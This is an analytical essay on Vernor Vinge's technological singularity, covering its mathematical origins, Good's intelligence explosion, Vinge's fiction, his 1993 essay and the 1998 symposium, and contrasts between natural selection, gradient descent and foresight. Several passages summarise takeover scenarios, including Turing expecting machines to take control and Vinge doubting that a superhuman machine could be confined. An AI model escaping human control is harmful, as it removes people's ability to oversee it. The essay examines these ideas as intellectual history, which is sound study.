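# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and the line between blind evolution and minds that redesign themselves

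## Where Vinge's singularity came from

Vernor Vinge used the term "technological singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and human models of the future stop working. This intelligence could be a computer, a network together with its users, a person whose brain is linked to a machine, or a biologically altered human. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compares the change to the rise of humans among the animals, because people can try things out in their heads instead of relying on natural selection to try them out in the world.

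Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science fiction writer. He was from Waukesha, Wisconsin, grew up in central Michigan as the son of geographers, and received his doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*. His first published story, "Apartness", appeared in the British magazine *New Worlds* in June 1965. His later fiction won five Hugo Awards, among the highest honours in science fiction, including one for the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). He died in La Jolla, California, on 20 March 2024. His idea of the singularity drew on both careers, applying a term from mathematics to a difficulty in writing fiction.

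### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an otherwise smooth function has no sensible value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero from above, and it has no value at zero. Some equations for growth over time also have a singularity. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size, dx/dt = kx, follows an exponential curve, which becomes very steep but stays finite at every date. If the quantity grows in proportion to the square of its size, dx/dt = kx², the solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which has a singularity at time T. A real population can't become infinite, so the equation must stop describing it some time before T.

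The term has a related meaning in physics. In *The Singularity* (1999), written for the Long Now Foundation, Stewart Brand explains that when a large enough star dies, it collapses until its gravity is too strong even for light to escape. The event horizon is the edge of the region from which nothing returns. The singularity lies at the centre, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, quoted by Brand, "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down."

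A black hole's horizon hides what is behind it from anyone outside, and at its centre general relativity fails. Vinge combined these two images in the 1983 magazine column where he first published his idea of the singularity, calling the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He took from physics the idea of a model failing. His singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite, and an exponential curve, however steep, would not count as a singularity.

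It is less clear how complete the failure is meant to be. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, Vinge said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 2001 he told the magazine *Locus* that the future would be "in some sense unknowable". The earlier claim is much harder to defend, since a single safe prediction about the world after the singularity would refute it.

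### Natural selection and gradient descent

Vinge contrasts deliberate thought with a process that improves things without it. Natural selection is the original example. It needs organisms that vary, pass their variations on, and leave different numbers of offspring because of them. Suppose one bacterium in ten million carries a copying error in its genes that happens to protect it from an antibiotic. Before the drug arrives, the error is useless, perhaps a slight burden. Then the drug kills nearly all the others, and within days the survivor's descendants fill the flask, without any bacterium having worked out how the drug operates.

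Natural selection is powerful but slow. Each trial is a living creature, and most failed trials end in death or fewer offspring. A species with 25-year generations gets about forty rounds of selection in a thousand years. Selection also favours what helps now, so a lineage rarely passes through a long series of worse designs to reach a better one.

Gradient descent is the procedure by which engineers train neural networks, the systems behind most current AI. A neural network is a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, its weights, which usually start out random. In training a language model, the computer feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, and turns the gap between the prediction and the real word into an error score, the loss. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the amount by which the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. This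 list of slopes is the gradient. The computer shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. A toy network with one weight w might have the loss (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3 and has slope 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the slope is −6 and the weight moves to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, so the weight moves to 1.08, and it keeps moving towards 3 in shrinking steps. Training a real network works the same way, with billions of weights and a very large number of steps.

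Each trial provides more information in gradient descent than in evolution. A mutation arises regardless of whether it will help, and selection only sorts the results, whereas the gradient gives the downhill direction for all the weights at once. In gradient descent, engineers also choose the data, the shape of the network and the score. They do not choose the weights, and they may have to study a finished network for a long time to find out how it works. Neither process includes an explanation of *why* a change helps. An aircraft designer has such an explanation when she works out on paper that a wing will flutter, so she can reject the wing without building it.

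### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and of computing, had died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

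This sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often print it as a saying of von Neumann's. Ulam puts von Neumann's words about the future of science in quotation marks in the sentence just before it, but uses none here. He gives no date for the conversation, and the sentence doesn't mention thinking machines.

It is also uncertain whether Ulam or von Neumann chose the phrase "essential singularity", and how strictly he meant it. In mathematics, the term describes wilder behaviour than that of 1/x, which heads towards infinity near zero. Near an essential singularity, such as that of e^(1/z) at zero when z may be a complex number, the function comes as close as one likes to every value without settling on any. Any mathematician of their standing knew this, and the strict sense would suit a future that nobody can forecast, but Ulam does not explain the choice.

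The second ancestor is an argument by Irving John Good, a British mathematician with research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He published it in 1965, but an acknowledgement reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* traces it to talks in October 1962 and January 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

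The first step in Good's argument holds by definition, because a machine that outdoes everyone at every intellectual task also outdoes them at designing machines. The explosion also requires that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without addressing this requirement. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

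Good's ideas about how to build an ultraintelligent machine get less attention than his idea of an intelligence explosion. He held that to design the machine "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both", and he offered his own theory, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that groups of brain cells act together as units. He expected the first machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and his theory to partly explain the machine's behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. So in Good's account, the builders only partly understand the first machine, and their understanding may not extend to its successors.

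Alan Turing saw a runaway coming before Good did. The timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes an earlier statement by Good from 1959 and, before that, a 1951 talk in which Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

Vinge distinguished his singularity from the earlier ideas of von Neumann and Good. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he granted that von Neumann had also foreseen an unknowable future, but said von Neumann attributed it to the advance of technology itself. Vinge's fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than human. In 1993 he had written that von Neumann appeared to be "still thinking of normal progress". Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected only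 a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He thought Good had described the runaway growth of intelligence correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

A century of ever faster invention, all of it by human beings, might well fit the description in Ulam's memoir, but it would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense. Vinge's condition would be met as soon as one laboratory produced a single mind well beyond any human one, even in a quiet decade, before the pace of anything else had changed. People confused the two ideas early. In Marc Stiegler's 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", a character credits Vinge with the singularity and then describes a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms everyone, which is closer to von Neumann's idea.

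### A problem in writing fiction

In 1962, the year of Good's first talk, Vinge was a high school senior who wanted to write a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. Since memory is the retrieval of information, he thought, hardware should be able to extend human reason. Decades later, he recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he had included some preliminary experiments on chimpanzees and described the whole plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the chimpanzee. He wrote the chimpanzee's story first and put off what he called "the important story, the one with a human hero". John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, also liked the chimpanzee and bought the story, "Bookworm, Run!", which appeared in 1966.

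Its hero, Norman Simmons, lives in a secret laboratory under northern Michigan with a link to the complete files of the United States government, of which the Library of Congress makes up barely a tenth. When he needs a pass code to open a door, he gets a mathematical report on pass codes instead, and screams. He still escapes, but he strays beyond the range of the link and becomes an ordinary animal again. The officials resolve never to try the experiment on a person, because a person might use such powers to conquer the world. Then they learn that the Soviet Union plans to enhance one of its leaders, and fear that they will have to do the same.

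"Bookworm, Run!" ends where a harder story, about an enhanced human, would begin. Olson observes in the review *Singularity* that an enhanced chimpanzee is about as intelligent as the reader. A clever eighteen-year-old can write from such a character's point of view, but an enhanced human would be more intelligent than both the reader and the author. Science fiction readers often repeat an anecdote in which Vinge submitted a story about an enhanced human and Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge does not mention the rejection in his introduction to "Bookworm, Run!", so the wording deserves some caution.

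Whether or not Campbell's letter influenced it, Vinge's early fiction keeps returning to the same difficulty. In *Grimm's World* (1969), his first novel, the title character is a misfit because her intelligence has no precedent on her planet, which is primitive enough for her brilliance to show. In "Bomb Scare" (1970), a species that has supervised its own evolution for more than 100,000 years turns out to descend from humanity. Its two representatives in the story are naughty children whose mother catches them about to blow up a star. In other stories, Vinge holds progress back. "Apartness" takes place after a nuclear war has devastated the Northern Hemisphere, and in "The Peddler's Apprentice" (1975), which he wrote with Joan D. Vinge, a planetary government forbids change.

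The novella "True Names" (1981) made Vinge's reputation. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual reality, an early version of what writers would soon call cyberspace, and face a colleague who wants absolute power over the world. It applied the idea of amplified minds to a network that many people use, rather than to a single laboratory animal.

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He told *Locus* it occurred to him there that if people ever produced a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, and the result would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us." He then published a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, the list on his university web page, he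 calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity."

In his *Omni* column, Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He said this prospect already troubled a number of science fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To keep the world intelligible, a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between. Vinge had used such a war himself in "Apartness", eighteen years earlier. Ten years after the column, he described writers as feeling "an opaque wall across the future".

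The novelists' complaint is weak evidence about the real future. Novelists may fail to imagine something for reasons unrelated to whether it will happen, and a writer who needs human characters has a motive to think the future becomes unimaginable once there are no humans in it. The complaint does identify a real obstacle, however. An author can give a character faster ships or a longer life without having either, but can't give a character better ideas than any human could have without first having those ideas.

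*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the obstacle by leaving the event out. Its characters have travelled forward in time inside "bobbles", impenetrable spheres in which time stands still. When they emerge, civilisation and everyone in it have vanished from the Earth. The survivors try to solve a murder and the larger question of where humanity went. They piece together the last years from what remains and find that innovations that once took years came within months, then within days, until the record stops. One explanation is the Singularity, which they define, in words Brand quotes, as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", models beyond human intelligence.

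The bobbles let Vinge write about people from before the singularity living in a world after it, where the evidence they have doesn't cover the event itself. In a 1985 afterword, he predicted that the singularity would really happen, within his readers' lifetimes. For *A Fire Upon the Deep*, published six years after *Marooned in Realtime*, he needed superhuman minds and human heroes to be alive at the same time, so he separated them by distance.

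## The argument of Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the abstract he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote informally, with asides about comic books and his own ageing imagination, and never set the argument out step by step. It comes down to five premises:

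1. Technology can create superhuman intelligence.
2. It can do so by four routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", human-computer interfaces, and biology.
3. Superhuman minds will drive much faster progress, which will include the creation of still greater minds.
4. If this can happen, competition will make it happen.
5. Human models of the future will then fail.

Vinge gave reasons to think that superhuman intelligence is possible and that competition would bring it about. He relied mainly on a comparison between humans and other animals to argue that progress would then speed up and human models would fail.

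### Four routes and one hardware trend

Vinge counted the variety of routes as a reason for confidence. How much confidence it adds depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has a 30 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. If they all depend on the same thing and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

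Vinge's routes are closer to the second case. He wrote that AI, networks and interfaces all depended largely on better computer hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), which reprints the essay with notes he wrote in 2003, adds that biology also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

Vinge also based his dates largely on the hardware trend. Computers had improved at a steady rate for decades, and he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. To keep his own deadline from shifting as time passed, Vinge added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He attached no probability to this range.

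He didn't derive the two dates from the hardware curve either. The closest he came was reporting a debate at an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain in ten to forty years, which gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own range. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

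If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap would close in fifteen years, after about ten doublings. A gap of ten billion times would take about 33 doublings, or fifty years, so even that gap could close in the early 2040s. Vinge thought the larger gap might mean that the singularity never came, because he doubted that the trend could continue that long by itself. Engineers need ever better design tools to build each new generation of chips. If they could not automate enough of the design work, he expected growth in computing power to level off in the early 2000s.

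People would then have some very powerful machines and no way to push them further. Vinge compared this outcome to the end of progress that the biologist Gunther Stent predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent had granted that developing transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast.

Vinge dealt more briefly with the view that machines cannot think at all. He called the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle "widely respected" but did not answer them. He reported instead that participants in a workshop on how to build a thinking machine generally believed minds could exist in something other than living tissue. These participants were not neutral, as Vinge half admitted with a joke about the workshop's title.

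Raw power would not be enough, in any case. Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so that machine intelligence would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. By 2003 he thought that he had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that people might have the hardware and still fail to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He expressed the worry as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's law being the observation that chips improve exponentially:

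maximum effectiveness of software = c × log(effectiveness of hardware)

Here c is a constant. Under this rule, going from one unit of hardware power to a thousand brings the same gain as going from a thousand to a million. If hardware improved exponentially, software would therefore improve only linearly. In 1998, when he first wrote the rule down for critics of his essay, Vinge said that he was not claiming it was true, and that it was "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. The rule still exposes the weakest part of his forecast, because it shows how the hardware trend could continue without producing a superhuman mind. His dates follow from the trend only if somebody can turn computing power into intelligence at a reasonable rate.

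### Faster progress, and whether anyone could stop it

Vinge based his claim that superhuman minds would speed up progress on his comparison with natural selection, which gives a reason to expect some acceleration but does not establish a rate. He then introduced self-redesign, writing that "there seems no reason why" progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent beings, on a still shorter timescale. His only support for this step was that he saw no reason against it.

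Vinge's definition therefore doesn't require self-redesign, though he expected it to follow from the singularity. If biologists produced a woman who far exceeded every other human thinker, she would meet his condition even if she never altered her own brain or built a successor. Self-redesign isn't sufficient either, because a program could constantly rewrite itself and remain no more intelligent than a mouse.

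In 1993 Vinge wavered on what defines the Singularity. He called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" when distinguishing his idea from von Neumann's, but a few pages later he said the same of the "intellectual runaway". The second definition would be much closer to Good's intelligence explosion. The first reading is better, because when Vinge restated his position in 1998, he kept superhuman intelligence and left out the runaway.

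Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, competition will make it happen, even if all the world's governments understand the threat and are "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

This argument is persuasive for small steps. A firm that gives up a slightly better design program loses business to its rivals, even if the program never leads to anything superhuman. The argument is less persuasive for the last step. Vinge insisted that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool, and he doubted that people could confine it by isolating it or building rules into it. A machine that its owners can't control may give them no advantage, and a government that believed this would have a reason to stop and to seek an agreement with its rivals.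 Vinge dismissed the possibility of an agreement without discussing how states might enforce one.

In 1998, Vinge described a scenario in which two states run military programmes to create a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever succeeds first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, the race speeds up, and both sides take enormous risks in the final hours. A government can keep going without believing that its own machine is safe, as long as it fears the other side's machine more. Vinge thought that this could end in human extinction.

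Vinge also became wary of his own attraction to the idea that the singularity was inevitable. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that it was both desirable and close to inevitable, Vinge said he wanted to agree, but warned that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true. Even in 1993 he had left room for choice about how the singularity would unfold, comparing it to an avalanche that a small push can start and perhaps direct, though it may not be clear which push is right.

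The essay offers no separate argument for its claim that human models fail. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the singularity, and he named the rise of humankind.

### The fast dog

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could be superhuman. Weak superhumanity is a human-level mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would have about 2,700 years of thought in one day of outside time. He guessed that such a mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, after living through tens of thousands of years.

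Vinge illustrated strong superhumanity, which is a difference in kind, by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He expected the reader to say no, because the dog would only have had more time to think about the things that dogs think about. He added in a parenthesis that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

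The dog example is reasonable evidence that speed cannot replace every other kind of mental ability, but it is a poorer guide to what a fast human could do. Dogs do not write things down, and a thousand years of human life has produced many insights that nobody had at the start. A person with a thousand years and a library might get much further than the dog while still thinking only in human ways.

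Vinge accepted that weak superhumanity could matter. In a mailing-list exchange (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he discussed uploading, the copying of a human brain into a computer. He wrote that the most conservative form of uploading would only make the mind faster, so uploaded people would not become much greater "within themselves", but to everyone else they would still be a form of superhumanity.

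Vinge admitted that strong superhumanity is harder to describe. In *Technological Singularity*, the version of the essay for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) suggests that such minds would exchange thoughts through channels with far more capacity than speech or writing. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thought that even an immortal human would have to become something similar, because after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. These features would make such a being very strange, but they do not by themselves show that it would be more intelligent than a human, since merging two minds need not produce a smarter one.

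The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity also reveals a gap in the five premises. Vinge wrote that if people can create a machine equal to a human, there is "little doubt" that they can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. This is reasonable for weak superhumanity, because a faster computer would run the same mind faster. Weak superhumanity might also be enough to speed up progress. But human models would fail only if strong superhumanity arrived, since a mind that thinks as people do, only faster, should remain fairly intelligible to them. The essay does not show that strong superhumanity would soon follow the weak kind.

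The transhumanist philosopher Max More made this objection in 1998. He had no doubt that human-level AI was achievable, but he saw no reason why it would immediately progress towards something greater. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists have not yet managed to make people smarter. Vinge replied that most people he had met could accept the step from human-level to superhuman machines but found the human-level machine itself unbelievable. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer More's objection.

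### Amplifying people

Most people who imagined superhuman beings were thinking of AI, but Vinge believed that "Intelligence Amplification", which meant raising human abilities through networks and better links between people and computers, was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to that mind ought to be easier than understanding it and then building a machine that does the same.

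Researchers were also already working on intelligence amplification, though most did not think of their work in those terms. Vinge proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, art that combined a machine's graphics with a person's taste, and decision software that took guidance from its users as well as giving it. He thought people vastly underestimated the Internet and that it was progressing faster than anything else on his list.

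Direct links to the brain were further off. A connection of even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might allow a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast new channel to an adult brain looked harder still, so Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection.

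Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than AI, because people would take part in the change instead of watching it, but he concluded that he could not promise this. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and humans had evolved for millions of years in conditions where losing a competition could be deadly. A mind that engineers built from scratch might be kinder. In a September 2005 talk he still recommended amplification, partly because it might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. He also passed on a warning from his friend Mike Gannis, who said that if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. As a remedy, Vinge proposed encouraging public research and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

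Amplification makes the threshold for superhuman intelligence hard to locate. Vinge claimed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that measure, the first superhuman minds had already arrived. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 exchange, applied the same reasoning to companies. He argued that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a firm can build one, so in terms of superhuman accomplishments, "the Singularity happened already." Vinge never said how far a group of people and machines must surpass its members, or how closely connected they must be, for the group to count as one superhuman mind. Without such a rule, his definition works much better for a single machine than for a network.

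### The 1998 symposium

More's and Sullivan's objections came from a symposium on Vinge's idea organised by the economist Robin Hanson. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson said that conversations about the singularity wandered so widely that people rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, and Vinge replied to each of the 13 who did. Good and Stent were invited but did not comment. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group with high hopes of transforming human life through technology. When Chislenko (1998) announced the symposium's publication in the magazine *Extropy Online* that November, he called the singularity highly controversial and quoted a description of it as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview". A later reprint under the same title (Brin, Broderick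 and colleagues, 2013) includes eight of the commentators.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. The first is that the creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This position is much milder than the essay's, because Vinge called plausible what the essay said "will" happen, and he dropped the dates, the speed and the argument from competition.

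Vinge also repeated that nothing has to become infinite. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had objected that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity. In the growth equation dx/dt = kx², for example, subtracting a term cx³ makes the quantity level off at k/c instead of growing without limit. Vinge agreed, and thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested something would become infinite. He liked the alternative "the transcendence", apart from its religious associations.

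The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate ideas in the word "singularity". Verticality is extremely rapid technological change, superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human ones, and unpredictability is the impossibility of knowing what comes afterwards. Any of them could occur without the others. Bostrom asked whether Vinge, if the first two came true and people could still predict a good deal, would say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and he had been partly wrong about it.

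Vinge answered that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, building objects molecule by molecule, would not produce a singularity without superintelligence, because the design problems would become too complex for people to handle. He was less decided about unpredictability. His second claim requires only that progress become harder to understand, but he still leaned intuitively towards the stronger view that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

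On the mailing list, Vinge sorted the possible futures into three groups: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all. In 2003 he would define a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control that takes a few hundred hours, and a soft one as a transition that takes decades or perhaps more than a century. On 15 September 1998, while remarking that it was foolish to bet, he ranked the particular scenarios from most to least likely:

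1. a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, which spread their work over many small computers;
2. no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its machines as a single organism, which Vinge expected to bring a very gentle takeoff.

Vinge gave no probabilities, so the list doesn't show whether he thought the top scenario was likely or only more likely than the others. He ranked the most abrupt outcome directly above complete failure and the gentle outcomes below both. His two claims are compatible with every scenario on the list except complete failure.

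Hanson found this exasperating. In his reply among the posts by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but kept them out of the concept and would not defend them. The complaint is fair about the timing. The two claims are easier to defend than the five premises because they leave out the dates and the speed, which had made the 1993 essay alarming.

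In 2003 Vinge still thought his range of dates, 2005 to 2030, was reasonable. In the 2005 talk he said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", but that it was the most likely future short of catastrophe. Two years later he gave the Long Now Foundation a talk that he lists as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" In a 2008 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he stood by 2030, provided that no disaster such as a nuclear war came first.

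## Blind search, foresight and self-redesign

Vinge expected a sudden change mainly because natural selection, humans and machines test possible solutions at such different speeds. Natural selection tests them on living creatures, so that "the world acts as its own simulator", as Vinge wrote in 1993. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection". Machines would run such simulations faster still, and he expected the resulting gap to be as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

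Vinge gave the same three stages in 1998, in a reply that Hanson quoted on the Extropians' mailing list. By then he put the human advantage at "several orders of magnitude", and he acknowledged that other animals also run simulations internally, though much less than people do. He also imagined one or two stages beyond the machines, an idea he called "a frail and indefensible conjecture".

Vinge's three stages differ in where the testing happens and how fast it goes. He doesn't use the word "blind" in this passage, or discuss the idea of self-understanding. Foresight doesn't require it, since a climber can picture a branch breaking under her weight and choose another without knowing how her brain produced the picture.

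### Four thresholds

The step from evolution to a superhuman machine could involve four different changes:

- *Foresight* is testing options in an internal model before trying them in the world.
- *Self-redesign* is changing the machinery that produces one's own intelligence, or building a successor with better machinery.
- *Self-understanding* is having a correct model of how one's own intelligence works, good enough to predict what a change to it will do.
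- *Exceeding humans* is outperforming the best people across intellectual work.

Vinge's singularity requires only a mind more intelligent than humans. Self-understanding includes a little foresight by definition, since it means predicting the effect of a change. Otherwise, each of the four can occur without the others.

Rats have some foresight but cannot redesign themselves. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats explore a maze that had no food in it for ten days. On the eleventh day the researchers put food at the end, and almost at once these rats made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. They had evidently learned the layout before there was any food to find.

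Self-redesign can happen without foresight or self-understanding. A program could search blindly for a better version of itself by making random changes to its own code, testing each altered copy on the same puzzles and keeping the copy with the best score. On a much smaller scale, people drank coffee to sharpen their minds for centuries before anyone knew what caffeine does in the brain. Conversely, a neuroscientist in the distant future might have a complete and correct model of her own brain but no instrument precise enough to alter it.

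Vinge thought people might create a superhuman mind without understanding it. He wrote that its arrival would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". In his 1998 replies, he said he would bet on failure if programmers kept to deterministic "software engineering". He would take the spread of less predictable, more biological methods as a sign that the singularity was coming, and he thought that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms.

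A superhuman mind might not understand itself. Vinge suggested that its self-aware part could be no deeper than a human's, with most of its thinking happening outside awareness, as it does in people. Such a mind would have extraordinarily good "intuition" but might be no better than a chess master at explaining where its ideas came from.

### Counting the trials

If natural selection gets one trial per 25-year generation and a person can imagine one trial a minute, the person can run about 13 million trials for each one of selection's. Vinge's "thousands of times" is much lower, which is sensible because he was comparing how fast problems get solved. Most imagined trials fail, people sleep, and a plan that seems to work may still fail in practice.

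The figure of 13 million also depends on choosing a species that reproduces slowly. For a bacterium that divides every half hour, the ratio is only 30. And the calculation assumes that selection runs one trial at a time, although every member of a population is a separate trial.

A litre of dense bacterial culture holds about a trillion cells. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, roughly one new cell in a thousand carries a new copying error, so the last doubling before the culture reaches that density produces about a billion mutants. The genome has around 4.6 million letters, and each can change into three others, so there are about 14 million possible single-letter changes. Each of these changes therefore occurs about 70 times on average in that one doubling. A person who imagined one mutant a minute without a break would need about 1,900 years to get through a billion.

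Vinge knew how powerful this kind of search is. Three years after the NASA symposium, in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) called the bacteria "a vast search and retrieval engine". He gave retrieval as much weight as search. Bacteria of very different kinds can pass genes to one another directly, so a useful gene does not have to arise again in every lineage. He compared them to a library holding some four billion years of solutions, many of them long out of use. He thought that an animal that loses a struggle usually dies and takes its solution with it, while bacterial losers often contribute genes to later winners.

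The sharing makes up for a severe weakness of blind search. Suppose resistance to a drug requires several particular letter changes at once, and none of them helps without the others. If N is the number of new cells, u the number of errors per cell and m the number of possible changes, a given combination of k simultaneous changes should turn up about

N × (u/m)ᵏ times.

In a flask of a trillion cells, with one error per thousand cells and 14 million possible changes, a given change appears about 70 times. A given pair of changes appears together in a cell in only about one flask in 200 million. Each further change that must occur at the same time makes the odds about 14 billion times worse. A neighbouring cell that already carries the finished gene can supply all the changes in one transfer.

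Foresight can avoid the same trap in another way. An engineer who understands why two changes would work together can go straight to that pair without trying millions of other pairs. A count of trials doesn't measure how much this is worth.

Chess gives some idea of its value. In a 1998 exchange with colleagues, Hal Finney argued that machine simulations would be faster, larger and more realistic than human ones, and offered the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider perhaps three. Kasparov lost by only 3½ games to 2½ because he knew enough about chess to ignore nearly every position the machine examined.

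Chess is also an unusually favorable case for simulation, because its rules are a perfect model of the game. Chemists have no such model of a bacterium inside a patient. They commonly need ten years or more to bring a new antibiotic into use, while resistance can appear in a flask within days. In 1996 Vinge described people "with our tiny computers and laboratories" struggling against bacterial evolution, and natural selection has often been faster. Faster computers help chemists only as far as their models are right. Where a model is missing or wrong, even a mind that simulates a million times faster has to wait for the experiment.

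Hanson used economic history to challenge the comparison. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as processors, including brains, get faster. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the speed of the brain stayed the same. He argued that computers then became vastly faster over the following century, but the rate of progress barely changed. Finney replied that simulation might matter only past a threshold that computers had perhaps not reached. That could be true, but it gives no reason to expect a particular speed-up once they reach it.

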